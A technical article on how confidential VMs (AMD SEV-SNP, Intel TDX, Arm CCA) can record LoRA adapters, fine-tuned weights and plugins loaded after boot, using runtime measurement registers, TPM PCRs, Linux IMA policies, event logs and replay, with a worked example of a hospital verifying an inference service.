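# Recording model artifacts loaded after a confidential VM boots: runtime registers, event logs and replay

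## What a confidential VM proves at boot, and what it leaves out

A confidential virtual machine (VM) is a VM whose memory the processor protects from the host that runs it. The host is the physical server's own software, especially the hypervisor, which creates and schedules VMs. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a customer's VM, so the customer has to rely on the provider's staff checks and access rules. The two main confidential VM designs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, encrypt each VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.

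According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the host cannot read the VM's memory or registers, the hardware detects tampering with that memory, and the VM can prove to an outsider what code it started with. These protections do not include availability, since the host can stop the VM at any time.

Engineers call the proof remote attestation. It works well for software that doesn't change after boot, but an AI service keeps loading fine-tuned weights, adapters and plugins while it runs, and each one changes what the service does.

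### The launch measurement and the quote

The launch measurement is a hash of the VM's initial contents, fixed before the VM runs its first instruction. AMD and Intel both compute it with SHA-384, a hash function that turns a byte string of any length into a 48-byte digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-384 digest.

On SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the chip builds the measurement page by page. For each page of initial memory, it computes a new digest by hashing together the previous digest, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. Changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the final value. Intel (2025) describes a similar process in the base specification of its TDX module, the Intel software that sits between the host and the VM. The host adds pages, the module hashes their addresses and contents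 into a running digest, and a final command closes it. After that command, any attempt to add more fails.

How much software the launch measurement covers depends on the platform. When the host boots a SEV-SNP guest directly, the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial RAM disk, the kernel command line and the initial CPU state. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the launch measurement of a TDX machine on Google Cloud covers only the virtual firmware, and measurements of the bootloader and kernel go into other registers during boot. Here, "boot measurements" means the launch measurement and whatever the firmware and bootloader record before the kernel starts.

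These values reach an outsider in a quote, which is a signed statement containing the register values and a nonce (a random number that the outsider picks for each request). Software in the VM passes the nonce to the processor in a 64-byte field, and the processor places it beside the measurements. On SEV-SNP, the security processor then signs them together with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip, and AMD certifies that key. On TDX, the TDX module's report carries an authentication code that only the same machine can check, so a separate quoting component checks it locally and signs a version for outsiders. Because the nonce is new each time, an old quote can't be passed off as a current one.

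*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, provides the standard terms for the parties. The attester, here the confidential VM, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against reference values, the digests it accepts as good. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. For example, a hospital deciding whether to send patient notes to an AI service is a relying party, and it may run the verifier itself.

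### A record that can only grow

Anything that happens after launch needs a place that is still open. A runtime register is a protected register that software in the VM can extend after launch but cannot overwrite. To extend it with a digest d is to replace its value R_old by

R_new = H(R_old || d)

where H is the hash function and || joins two byte strings end to end.

If a register starts at zero and the VM loads an artifact with digest d₁, the register becomes R₁ = H(0 || d₁). Loading a second artifact, with digest d₂, changes it to R₂ = H(R₁ || d₂). Malicious code in the VM might try to hide the second load by returning the register to R₁. It can't write R₁ directly and can only extend the register again, so it would have to find an x for which H(R₂ || x) = R₁. That requires inverting the hash function, which would take roughly 2³⁸⁴ attempts for SHA-384. Further extensions don't help,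 because every later value builds on R₂. A TDX register returns to zero when the host rebuilds the VM, but rebuilding also removes the loaded artifacts from memory.

This protects the record only if measuring comes before use. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026), a study of how Linux and Windows record their own startup, describes the rule that each boot component measures the next one before passing control to it. By the time a malicious component runs, its digest is already in the register, and the component cannot remove it.

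The event log is the ordered list of what software extended into the registers, kept outside them in ordinary memory or storage. A verifier needs it because a register holds 48 bytes no matter how many loads it records. Xing (2024) pointed out in *tsm*, which proposes a Linux interface for such registers, that the value alone is not fully informative.

Replay means recomputing a register's value from the event log, one extend at a time, and comparing the result with the value in the quote. If they match, the entries in the log are the ones that were extended into the register, in that order.

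### One base model and three adapters

The running example is a confidential VM that serves one base model and three LoRA adapters, A, B and C. It loads each adapter the first time a request calls for it. The server program could be vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. Three kinds of artifact can arrive in such a VM after boot.

A LoRA adapter is a small set of low-rank weight updates added to a frozen base model. For a weight matrix W₀, the adapter supplies two thin matrices U and V, and the server computes with W₀ + (α/r)·UV, where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers for that matrix, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, used an adapter of 392 such thin matrices for a small 28-layer model. They also ran it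 with the scale set to zero, which loads the real adapter but cancels its contribution. The adapter's digest is therefore not enough to establish what the service computes, which also depends on the base model and the scaling configuration, and both count as artifacts.

A full fine-tune is a complete new set of weights that replaces the base model's. It is as large as the base model, so it takes longer to hash than an adapter, but the server treats both as sets of numbers.

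vLLM accepts plugins that decide where adapters come from, and these plugins run as code inside the server. While a bad adapter can make the model give bad answers, a bad plugin can load other artifacts without recording them, so the plugin's digest has to be in the register before it executes.

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* page documents how loading works in practice. An operator can send the running server a request with an adapter's name and path. Or a plugin can act when a customer asks for a name that the server has not yet loaded, and fetch the adapter from a local directory, from the model repository Hugging Face or from cloud storage. The server can also replace an adapter in place under its old name, which suits reinforcement learning, where the weights keep changing. The name "B" therefore identifies nothing over time; only a digest does. The same page warns against using runtime loading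 in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* page describes the same kind of loading, without a restart, in its Dynamo serving software.

Suppose the VM boots at 09:00. At 10:00 a customer's request names adapter B, and the server downloads B from cloud storage and starts using it. At 10:05 the hospital sends a nonce and receives a quote. The signature is valid, the nonce is correct, and the launch measurement matches the reference value. The nonce proves that the quote is recent, but the launch measurement in it dates from 09:00, before the VM executed its first instruction. That measurement would be identical if the storage provider had supplied a doctored B or if the VM had loaded no adapter at all.

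According to Asad and colleagues, the launch measurement leaves out filesystems that the VM mounts from disk, code that it downloads and later state changes. On that account, the measurement usually leaves out even the base model, because the weights sit on a disk that the VM mounts after launch. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that basic attestation, as providers deploy it, covers only the initial launch state, although a full virtual machine keeps changing as it loads drivers and programs.

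One option is to forbid changes. Li and colleagues packed their application into a read-only image inside the initial RAM disk, so that the boot measurements cover it, and their service accepts one approved adapter and rejects any attempt to overwrite it. This works well for a single adapter but is awkward for three loaded on demand. The operator could write the digests of A, B and C into the measured image and have the loader (the code that fetches an artifact and puts it into use) reject everything else. The hospital would then know that no fourth adapter can load, but not whether B has loaded, and each new version of B would require a new image and a restart. To keep loading adapters freely, a service has to record each load as it happens.

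### Who is hostile and who is trusted

We assume the worst case, in which the host, the storage and the network are hostile. This is not a judgement on any cloud company. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, the Linux kernel's own statement of the problem by Reshetova and Bilbao, refers to a "potentially misbehaving host". Such a host controls all data passing between the VM and its disks and network cards. It can change bytes in adapter B, deliver last month's version of B instead of today's, or deliver nothing.

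The verifier trusts the processor and its maker's signing keys. It trusts the guest kernel (the kernel inside the VM) and the loader only after accepting their boot measurements, because the host that supplies those files may be hostile. Li and colleagues tested this on real TDX hardware by booting one VM with a modified program that still reported its old name and another with changed boot parameters. The checks rejected both before anyone released a secret.

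Acceptance depends on the verifier's policy. The cloud platform in those experiments reported that its security version was out of date. A strict verifier would have refused it, but the researchers chose to allow it. Acceptance also does not mean the code is correct. If the accepted kernel has an exploitable flaw, an attacker can use it after boot without changing the launch measurement.

Denial of service is out of scope because a host that controls the power supply can always stop the VM. Side-channel attacks, such as inferring secrets from timing, and physical attacks on a running machine are also out of scope. Excluding physical attacks matters because, as Asad and colleagues note, the company that runs the distrusted hypervisor usually also houses the hardware, and researchers have shown practical physical attacks on current designs.

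### What the verifier's knowledge rests on

Under this threat model, "the verifier knows which adapters the service has loaded" depends on five premises.

1. Trusted code measures every load. If some second route into the server loads adapter C without extending the register, the log lists A and B, replay succeeds, and the verifier wrongly concludes that C is absent. Lacko and Švenda point out that replay tests whether a log is correct, while nobody yet has a reliable and scalable test of whether it is complete. Their own survey of Linux systems from 2020 to 2025 found inconsistent measurements of some system services.

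2. The service uses the same bytes that the trusted code measured. A loader that hashes a file and then opens it again by its path may get a different file the second time. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) lists the substitution of model weights after measurement among the attacks on attested AI services.

3. The register is sound: no attacker can reset it, overwrite it or forge the signature on its value. Lacko and Švenda cite demonstrations in which attackers reset certain security chips without restarting the computer and then fed them false measurements. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the root signing secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which is enough to forge reports from the affected chips.

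4. The log explains the register. The log itself needs no protection against alteration, because replay exposes any change. It does have to survive. If the host deletes the entry for adapter A, the verifier can tell that something is missing but cannot work out what, and has to refuse.

5. The verifier can judge what the log contains. An entry for B is a digest, and it helps only a verifier that holds a reference value for B. As Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, argues, a digest identifies an artifact and guarantees nothing about its behaviour. When the artifact is proprietary, the verifier cannot compute the reference value for itself and has to take it from the developer. If B is a private adapter, then, the hospital can confirm that the VM loaded the file its owner calls B, and for what that file does to the model's answers it has only the owner's word.

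## Registers that software can extend after boot

Two kinds of runtime register are in wide use, and how far a verifier can trust a register depends on its kind. Intel TDX gives each confidential VM four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs). A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip or a program that imitates one, has 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Both kinds follow the extend rule, but they differ in when they reset, who signs them and how many are free for an AI service to use.

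### The TDX registers

TDX stores the launch measurement in a separate register, MRTD. According to Intel, the host may leave a page's contents out of this measurement if the VM's own code will wipe the page before use. Leaving them out changes the final value, so the verifier would notice if the host used this option to add unmeasured code.

The four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero when the host builds the VM. To extend one, the guest kernel calls the TDX module through TDG.MR.RTMR.EXTEND with the register's number and a 48-byte digest, and the module computes the new value with SHA-384. No call writes a value directly or resets a register to zero. Ordinary programs can't call the module themselves, because the processor allows the underlying instruction only in kernel mode.

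Intel gave the RTMRs the same extend rule as PCRs and expected virtual firmware to use them in place of a TPM during boot. In Intel's firmware code, a boot component specifies a PCR number, and the code maps it to an RTMR, hashes the data, extends the register and adds a log entry. *The Realm Measurements Log*, a design document for Arm's confidential VMs, reproduces the mapping: PCRs 1 and 7 become RTMR0, PCRs 2 to 6 become RTMR1, and PCRs 8 to 15 become RTMR2. PCR 0 corresponds to MRTD, which firmware can't extend, so a request to extend PCR 0 returns an error.

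On Google Cloud's TDX machines, the registers hold the following:

- RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, including the hardware description tables that the host supplies and the Secure Boot settings.
- RTMR1 covers the bootloader.
- RTMR2 covers the kernel and its command line.
- RTMR3 is user-defined.

An ordinary boot therefore leaves RTMR3 at zero. This is only a convention. The TDX module treats all four registers alike, so a loader could put adapter digests in RTMR2. But then RTMR2 would differ between two VMs with the same kernel and different adapters, so the hospital could no longer compare it with one reference value. With the adapters in RTMR3, the hospital can check the boot registers against fixed values and use the load events only to explain the value of RTMR3.

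The quote also contains a few 48-byte fields that the host sets before launch and nobody can change afterwards. One of them, MRCONFIGID, identifies the VM's configuration. An operator could put the hash of a list of approved adapters there and have the loader check its list against that hash. This would avoid building a new image for every new version of B, but the other drawbacks of a fixed list would remain.

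### The TPM's registers

Each PCR holds a separate value for each hash function, and the full set of registers for one hash function is called a bank. The vTPM that Google Cloud offers its confidential VMs is a TPM implemented in software, and it has banks for SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-384.

The loader has to extend every bank that a verifier might check. If it extends only the SHA-256 bank, an intruder can extend the SHA-384 bank with digests it chooses and write a matching log, and a verifier that checks only the SHA-384 bank will accept that log. The SHA-1 bank is unsafe even when the loader extends it. Researchers know how to construct two files with the same SHA-1 digest, so a supplier could prepare a harmless adapter and a harmful one that leave the same value in the register.

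Although 24 registers sounds like plenty, UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list of which Linux component uses which PCR, describes them as a scarce resource. Firmware uses PCRs 0 to 7. The operating system may use 8 to 15, and all eight already have users:

- The bootloader GRUB extends PCRs 8 and 9.
- IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture), the part of the Linux kernel that hashes files when programs use them, extends PCR 10.
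- systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, extends PCRs 11, 12, 13 and 15.
- shim, a small program that starts before the bootloader, extends PCR 14.

PCRs 16 to 23 can return to their starting values while the machine is running, even though they look more available. PCR 16 is for debugging. According to ZEDEDA's *TPM PCR Index Security Implications*, software can reset it from any locality (a TPM's term for the privilege level of whoever sends a command), and it is not intended for attestation. Ordinary software can also reset PCR 23, which is for applications and would otherwise seem to suit adapters. PCRs 17 to 22 serve the dynamic root of trust, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*. In that procedure, the processor starts a fresh measured environment on a running machine, and the registers reset.

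An intruder who can reset the register can hide an artifact that the VM loaded. Suppose the loader records adapters in PCR 23 and loads adapter B, then an unapproved adapter C. An intruder with access to the TPM resets PCR 23 to zero, extends it with only B's digest and deletes C from the log. The quote is genuine and the log replays correctly, so the hospital concludes that the VM loaded only B.

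#### Why a PCR read can disagree with a quote

A TPM 2.0 quote contains a signed hash of the selected PCRs rather than their values, which the attester sends separately, according to *TPM2 Quote*, a reference page on the command. The attester reads the values with a different command, and another process can extend a PCR between the two commands.

An attester may read PCR 10 as R₅ just before the kernel measures another file and changes the register to R₆. The TPM then signs a hash of R₆, which doesn't match the verifier's hash of R₅, although nobody has tampered with anything. A common remedy is to read, quote and read again, starting over if the two reads differ. This works well for registers that settle after boot, but less well for PCR 10, which IMA may extend many times a minute, and each retry requires another slow signature.

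A plain register read proves nothing to an outsider. Bottomley (2025), in the Linux kernel mailing-list exchange *tpm*, explains that nobody relies on such reads, because anyone who needs assurance asks for a quote. The verifier can also replay the log and hash the result instead of using the read values.

TDX avoids the mismatch because a single call captures all four RTMR values in the report that the quoting component signs. The event log is still sent separately, so it can be newer or older than the quote.

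| | TDX RTMR | TPM PCR |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 per VM, of which RTMR3 is normally free | 24, of which 0–15 already have users |
| Reset | Only when the host rebuilds the VM | 0–15 when the TPM restarts; 16 and 23 on command; 17–22 at a dynamic launch |
| Hash | SHA-384 | One value per bank, for example SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-384 |
| Signer | A quoting component outside the VM, with a key that Intel's infrastructure certifies | The TPM or vTPM, with its own attestation key |
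| What the signature covers | The register values | A hash of the selected values |
| Who can extend | The guest kernel, and programs to which it gives write access | Any software that can send commands to the TPM |

The entries on resetting and signing hold for a vTPM only as far as the software TPM can be trusted, which depends on where it runs.

### The Linux interface

Since version 6.16, released in 2025, the Linux kernel has presented the TDX registers as files. They are in the directory

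`/sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements/`

Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists `mrtd:sha384`, `mrconfigid` and two similar configuration fields as read-only. Reading any of the files `rtmr0:sha384` to `rtmr3:sha384` returns that register's current value, and writing to one extends the register with the bytes written. A program that writes x and then reads the file therefore gets SHA384(R_old || x), where R_old is the register's value before the write.

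A write must start at the beginning of the file and be exactly 48 bytes long, or the kernel returns an error. The loader has to write the raw bytes of the SHA-384 digest. Command-line hashing tools print the digest as 96 hexadecimal characters, so a script that copies this text into the file will fail.

The file name includes the hash function so that new functions can be supported later. TPM 2.0 allows new hash functions beside old ones, and *tsm-mr*, the kernel patch that introduced the interface, notes that confidential VMs may need the same flexibility. *Measurement Registers*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the general library behind the files. Each platform's driver declares which registers are readable, which are writable and which are "live", meaning the value may differ from what a program last wrote. The kernel rereads a live register from the hardware when its copy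 is out of date.

By default, any program in the VM can read these files, but only root, the administrator account, can write to them. An operator who doesn't want to run the whole inference server as root can give the loader's account write access to RTMR3 alone, or have a small privileged helper extend the register. After each write, the loader can read the register and compare its value with the expected one. If they differ, another program has also extended RTMR3.

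Xing, who proposed the interface, gave the example of extending an RTMR with a container image's digest before running the container. Likewise, the loader hashes adapter B, writes the digest to `rtmr3:sha384` and only then passes B to the server. The write doesn't create a log entry, an omission that kernel developers disputed, so the loader has to keep its own log.

### One extension by hand

To make the arithmetic easier to follow, this example uses two-digit numbers instead of 48-byte values and a toy rule instead of SHA-384. The rule is to write the two numbers side by side, square the result and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. B's digest is 41 and A's is 17.

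RTMR3 starts at 00, and the server loads B first. Joining 00 and 41 gives 41, and 41² is 1,681, which is 17 × 97 + 32, so RTMR3 becomes 32.

The server then loads A. Joining 32 and 17 gives 3,217, whose square is 10,349,089, and the remainder is 62, which is the value in the quote. The hospital receives a log with the entries 41 and 17, repeats the two steps and also gets 62. If the server had loaded A before B, the result would have been 61, so the register's value depends on the loading order as well as the digests.

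Under the toy rule, an intruder who wants to hide A by returning the register to 32 needs at most a hundred attempts to find a value that works. Extending with 49 gives 6,249, whose square leaves a remainder of 32. The intruder could then delete the last two entries, and the log with B alone would replay correctly. The same search is infeasible against SHA-384, which is why nobody can erase an entry's effect on a real register.

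In the real extension, the TDX module hashes 96 bytes, which are 48 zero bytes followed by B's digest. This takes the same short time for any artifact. Hashing the artifact itself is slow and can mean reading many gigabytes for a full fine-tune.

### Arm CCA

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) has nearly the same layout as TDX. Each confidential VM, or "realm", has one Realm Initial Measurement, which is fixed at launch, and four Realm Extensible Measurements, which software can extend later. The hash function is SHA-256 or SHA-512, depending on the realm's configuration, so a loader can't assume 48-byte digests.

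In April 2026, Mujawar's *arm64/virt* proposed exposing these registers in Linux through the same kind of files. The kernel developer Jason Gunthorpe objected that programs would have no general way to tell whether a machine offered these files, a TPM or another platform's equivalent. He also questioned the use of register values read without a signature. Suzuki Poulose, who defended the patches, agreed that Linux needs a common subsystem for measurement and attestation. Until it has one, a loader that runs on several platforms needs separate code for each. AMD SEV-SNP has only a launch measurement, so it needs a substitute for runtime registers.

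### What a privileged process can do to the register

No process in the VM can erase an entry from an RTMR, but any process with write access can add one. In the running example, that includes a vLLM plugin if the operator runs the server as root.

Such a process can extend RTMR3 with random bytes and log nothing. Replay will then fail until the host rebuilds the VM, because nobody can undo the extension. The hospital stops using the service, which is inconvenient but safe.

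A false entry is more dangerous. The TDX module and the kernel accept any 48 bytes and can't check that they are the digest of something the server loaded. A compromised plugin could extend RTMR3 with B's digest and add a matching log entry while the server kept using an older version of B. Whether this matters depends on the hospital's rule. If the VM must never have loaded an unapproved adapter, false entries can't help an attacker, because they only add to what the hospital has to approve. But one false entry is enough to satisfy a rule that the VM must have loaded B. A verifier that relies on the presence of an entry therefore has to trust every process that could have written it.

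Unlike these processes, the host can't extend an RTMR, except in TDX's debug mode, which lets it inspect and change the VM's state. The quote includes an attributes field that shows whether debug mode is on. If it is, the verifier has to reject the VM, whatever the register values are.

The shortage of registers causes problems even when every process is honest. Suppose a container runtime and the adapter loader both extend RTMR3, and each keeps its own log. Neither log alone replays to the register's value, because each is missing the other's entries. If the verifier has both logs but no record of how their entries interleave, it would have to try every possible merging. Two logs of ten entries each can merge in 184,756 ways, and two logs of fifty in about 10²⁹.

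In the discussion of Xing's proposal, Bottomley argued that subsystems that don't trust each other need their own register and log, so that a verifier can replay each separately. TDX can't provide this for more than one application, since boot software already uses three of its four registers. The practical alternative is for one process to control RTMR3 and its log and record loads for the others, which must then all trust it. On a TPM, taking over a PCR that another component uses has the same effect, and the UAPI Group warns that this is likely to cause problems, especially if the components keep separate logs. systemd has begun to address the shortage by keeping additional registers, called NvPCRs, in the TPM's non-volatile storage.

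Some registers also protect keys. A TPM can refuse to release a disk encryption key unless certain PCRs have expected values, and newer TDX modules can derive a storage key from chosen RTMRs. The operator must be able to predict the values of these registers. Three adapters that each load at most once, in any order, can leave a register in 16 states, and twenty adapters can leave it in more than 10¹⁸. If the loader extends a register that protects a key, the first load of B may lock the service out of its own data the next time it tries to use that key.

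A person with physical access to the hardware can extract the keys its quotes depend on and sign any register values, as researchers demonstrated in 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this on a TDX machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, so a strict policy on security versions would not have caught it. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Where physical access is a concern, a verifier therefore needs evidence, apart from the quote, of where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started to check the machine's location or to accept only listed processors.

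## Measurement by the kernel with Linux IMA

Some code in the VM has to compute an artifact's digest before a register can be extended with it. The Linux kernel is well placed to do this because programs have to go through it to open files. IMA hashes the file when a program opens it and records the digest.

The main argument for measurement by the kernel is that a verifier has to trust only the kernel when IMA measures a container, whereas it would also have to trust a separate measuring program. Bottomley made this argument in the mailing-list discussion of Ortiz's *tsm: Runtime measurement registers ABI* (2024), an early proposal to let programs extend RTMRs. In the running example, a compromised vLLM plugin could falsify a log that vLLM keeps, but it can't stop the kernel from recording a file the plugin opens. IMA's weakness is that it records only files, so it misses an adapter that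 reaches the server's memory without being stored as a file.

### From an opened file to an extended register

Suppose vLLM opens the weight file of adapter B. Five things happen before it can read a byte:

1. The open call reaches a hook, which is a point in the kernel where IMA's code runs. IMA has separate hooks for opening a file (`FILE_CHECK`), mapping it into memory as executable code (`MMAP_CHECK`) and running it as a program (`BPRM_CHECK`).
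2. IMA compares the event with its policy, a list of rules. If no `measure` rule matches, IMA does nothing more and leaves no record.
3. IMA reads the whole file and hashes it.
4. IMA appends a record to its event log, which it keeps in kernel memory.
5. IMA extends PCR 10 of the TPM.

According to *IMA Event Log* in the IMA documentation, IMA writes each record to the log before extending the register, so a log can contain a few records newer than a quote but always contains every record the quote covers.

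According to *Policy Syntax* in the IMA documentation, measurement never blocks access to a file. If the storage provider supplies a doctored B, vLLM opens it as usual, and the hospital learns of the tampering only from the record.

A separate IMA function, appraisal, can block access. An `appraise` rule makes the kernel refuse a file unless its metadata contains a valid hash or signature, and the rule can require a signature. Unlike a fixed list in the boot image, a signature requirement lets B's owner release a new version by signing it. One record format also stores the signature in the log, so the hospital can check it instead of holding a reference value for every version. Older versions of B also have valid signatures, so a hospital that cares which version the server opened still has to compare digests.

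### What a record contains

Each record follows a template, and the usual one is `ima-ng`. In the kernel's text version of the log, the record for B would look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

`10 5e0c…9a ima-ng sha256:c41d…07 /srv/adapters/b/adapter_model.safetensors`

| Field | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PCR index | `10` | The register that IMA extends |
| Template hash | `5e0c…9a` | SHA-1 hash of the template data, which are the last two fields with their lengths |
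| Template name | `ima-ng` | The record's format |
| File digest | `sha256:c41d…07` | The hash function and the hash of the file's contents |
| File name | `/srv/adapters/b/…` | The path that the kernel used to reach the file |

IMA doesn't extend the PCR with the file digest itself. If t stands for the template data, the extension is

R_new = H(R_old || H(t))

where H is the hash function of the bank. The log shows only the SHA-1 version of H(t), so a verifier that checks the SHA-256 bank has to compute SHA-256 over t for itself. Some kernels instead extend the SHA-256 bank with the SHA-1 value and 12 zero bytes, according to the IMA documentation. The verifier has to know which scheme the kernel uses. The padded one is no safer than the SHA-1 bank.

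The file name is part of t, so nobody can change it in the log without breaking replay. But like an adapter's name in vLLM, it is only a hint about the file's contents. If an operator copies B to a second path, the log gains a second record with the same digest.

A LoRA adapter normally consists of a weight file and a small configuration file with the rank r and the scaling constant α. vLLM opens both files, so IMA can record both. A scale that code sets in memory, such as the zero scale in Li and colleagues' experiment, never appears in the log.

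### Which rules catch an adapter

The obvious rule would be to measure everything under `/srv/adapters`, but IMA has no condition for a path. The IMA documentation explains that a file can be anywhere and can have links, so its name doesn't identify it. A rule can instead use:

- the event: the hook, and whether the program opens the file to read, write, append or execute;
- the process: its user and group IDs, or its security label under a system such as SELinux;
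- the file: its owner, group or security label;
- the filesystem: its type or its UUID, an identifier stored on the disk. Since late 2025, a rule can also distinguish between filesystems that run through FUSE, which operators often use to mount cloud storage as a directory.

A rule matches only if all its conditions hold. For each kind of action, the kernel applies the first rule that matches, so exclusions usually come first.

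The default policy would miss B in many installations. According to the Linux kernel's *ima_policy* (2008), a reference that developers have since updated, it measures every program and every file mapped as executable, but other files only when root opens them. An operator who sensibly runs vLLM under an ordinary account gets no record of any adapter. This short policy would catch them, if vLLM's account has user ID 990:

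```
dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0
dont_measure fsmagic=0x62656572
measure func=POLICY_CHECK
measure func=BPRM_CHECK
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=990
```

The first two lines exclude `/proc` and `/sys`, whose "files" are constantly changing views of kernel data. The next three cover new IMA policy files, programs, and shared libraries. The last line covers the adapters because it applies to every file that vLLM opens for reading. The `^` extends it to files that vLLM opens for both reading and writing.

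A rule based on the adapter disk's UUID or the files' owner would produce a shorter log, but both are stored on the disk, which the host controls. The host could change the UUID so that the rule never matched, and vLLM would load a doctored B without a record. Security labels on files have the same problem unless the VM encrypts and authenticates the disk. The host can't change the user ID of the running process, because it is in the VM's protected memory.

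The drawback of the broader rule is that it adds a record for every Python module and settings file that vLLM reads. The last rule also doesn't match if a helper program opens the file under another account and passes the open file to vLLM, because the kernel checks the helper's user ID.

#### Recording the policy itself

Adapter C could be missing from the log because it was never loaded or because the policy did not require measuring it, so the hospital needs to know which rules were in force. Until recently, root could write rules directly into the policy file without the kernel measuring or appraising them, unless the kernel was configured to require signed policies. The `POLICY_CHECK` rule applied only when root gave the kernel the name of a file to load.

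Two commits of 4 August 2026 in the Linux kernel's IMA directory close this gap. One adds a record named `ima_policy_loaded`, which stores the text of the policy when it takes effect. The kernel enables this record through its architecture-specific rules when signed policies aren't mandatory. The other adds `ima_policy_written`, which captures whatever a program writes to the policy file, even if the kernel then rejects it. The kernel makes this record before parsing the text, so an attempt to exploit a bug in the parser would leave a trace.

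The hospital can now read the rules from the log, check their hash against the record, and refuse the service if the line with `uid=990` is missing. The commits predate Linux 7.3, which came out on 18 October, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Many VM images still use older kernels, which need the policy to be part of the measured boot image.

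### Weight files of many gigabytes

Hashing a 100-megabyte adapter takes a fraction of a second. A base model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, and at 1.5 gigabytes per second the kernel needs about a minute and a half to hash it. The program that opened the file must wait for the hash to finish before it can start reading the file.

fs-verity, a Linux filesystem feature, replaces the single long hash with a tree. The kernel divides the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. With SHA-256, 128 of these hashes fill another block, which the kernel hashes in turn, and so on up to a single root. For the 140-gigabyte file, this gives about 34 million data blocks, four levels of hashes above them and 1.1 gigabytes of extra storage. The fs-verity digest is a hash of the root together with some metadata, such as the file's size. Once someone has enabled fs-verity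 on a file, nobody can change its contents through the filesystem.

When vLLM opens such a file, IMA can record the existing digest without reading the 140 gigabytes. The kernel then checks each block against the tree as vLLM reads it and returns a read error if the block doesn't match. This protects against a disk that supplies different bytes later.

If the VM downloads a full fine-tune at 10:00, it still has to read and hash the whole file once to build the Merkle tree and enable fs-verity. Using fs-verity saves the most hashing when the operator prepares a weight disk in advance and attaches it to many VMs.

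To use fs-verity for a weight disk, the operator adds one rule before the last line of the policy:

`measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=990 fsuuid=… digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2`

The UUID is safe to use here because if the host changes it, this rule no longer matches, so the kernel follows the general rule and hashes the file in full. If a file on the disk lacks fs-verity, the record contains an all-zero digest, which the hospital should treat as a failure.

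The `ima-ngv2` template puts `verity:` or `ima:` before the digest. The verifier has to check this prefix because an fs-verity digest is an ordinary hash of a short descriptor. An attacker could save that descriptor as a small file, and the file's plain SHA-256 hash would equal the fs-verity digest of the genuine weights. The reference value also has to be an fs-verity digest, since the SHA-256 hash that a developer publishes beside a download won't match.

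### Files that change while a program reads them

A digest is of little use if another process is rewriting the file. IMA can't undo the read, but it detects when one process opens a measured file for reading while another has it open for writing, or the reverse. It then logs a violation record with an all-zero template hash and extends the PCR with all ones. During replay, the verifier has to replace each all-zero template hash with all ones.

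In the running example, this happens if vLLM opens B at 10:00 while the downloader is still writing it. The hospital can't tell which bytes vLLM received, so it should refuse the service even if a normal record for B follows. The operator can avoid the problem by downloading to a temporary name, closing the file and then renaming it.

Since March 2025, the kernel has limited how many violations it records for the same file, so one recorded violation may represent several overlaps. The kernel detects only writers inside the VM. A host that rewrites blocks on the disk doesn't open a file, so the kernel records no violation.

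### Hard cases for an AI service

#### Adapter A loads twice

vLLM may drop A from memory and load it again an hour later. The kernel remembers that it has measured A's file and, if the file hasn't changed, neither hashes it again nor adds a record. The log shows that vLLM opened A at least once after boot and doesn't show how often, or whether A is still in use.

If the file has changed, the kernel hashes it again. If the filesystem can't report changes, the kernel treats the file as changed. Another commit from August 2026 makes the kernel discard the cached result as soon as a program truncates the file.

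The kernel checks each new record against a table of earlier ones and omits exact duplicates, which can mislead a verifier. Suppose vLLM loads version 1 of model artifact A, then version 2 from the same path, then version 1 again after the operator restores it. The third record would be identical to the first, so the kernel omits it, and the log ends with version 2 while the server uses version 1. A hospital can still use the log to check that every loaded version is acceptable, but it will misidentify the current version if it relies on the last record.

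An operator can turn off the table by building the kernel with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`. IMA then records the restored version separately, but it still doesn't record a reload of an unchanged file.

#### The loader decrypts an adapter in memory

If B's owner distributes it as an encrypted file, vLLM's loader opens that file and decrypts it in its own memory, so IMA records the digest of the encrypted file. The hospital can use this digest if it has a reference value for exactly that file and trusts the loader's decryption, but each new encryption of the same adapter has a different digest.

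Disk encryption avoids this problem because it works below the filesystem. The kernel decrypts the data before IMA hashes them, so the record contains the digest of the decrypted adapter.

#### An adapter is on tmpfs

tmpfs is a filesystem in memory, and loaders use it for temporary files because it is fast. The default policy excludes it, since temporary files rarely have reference values. Kernel developers narrowed the exclusion in January 2025, but it still covers an ordinary read. The policy above has no such exclusion, so it catches an adapter on tmpfs.

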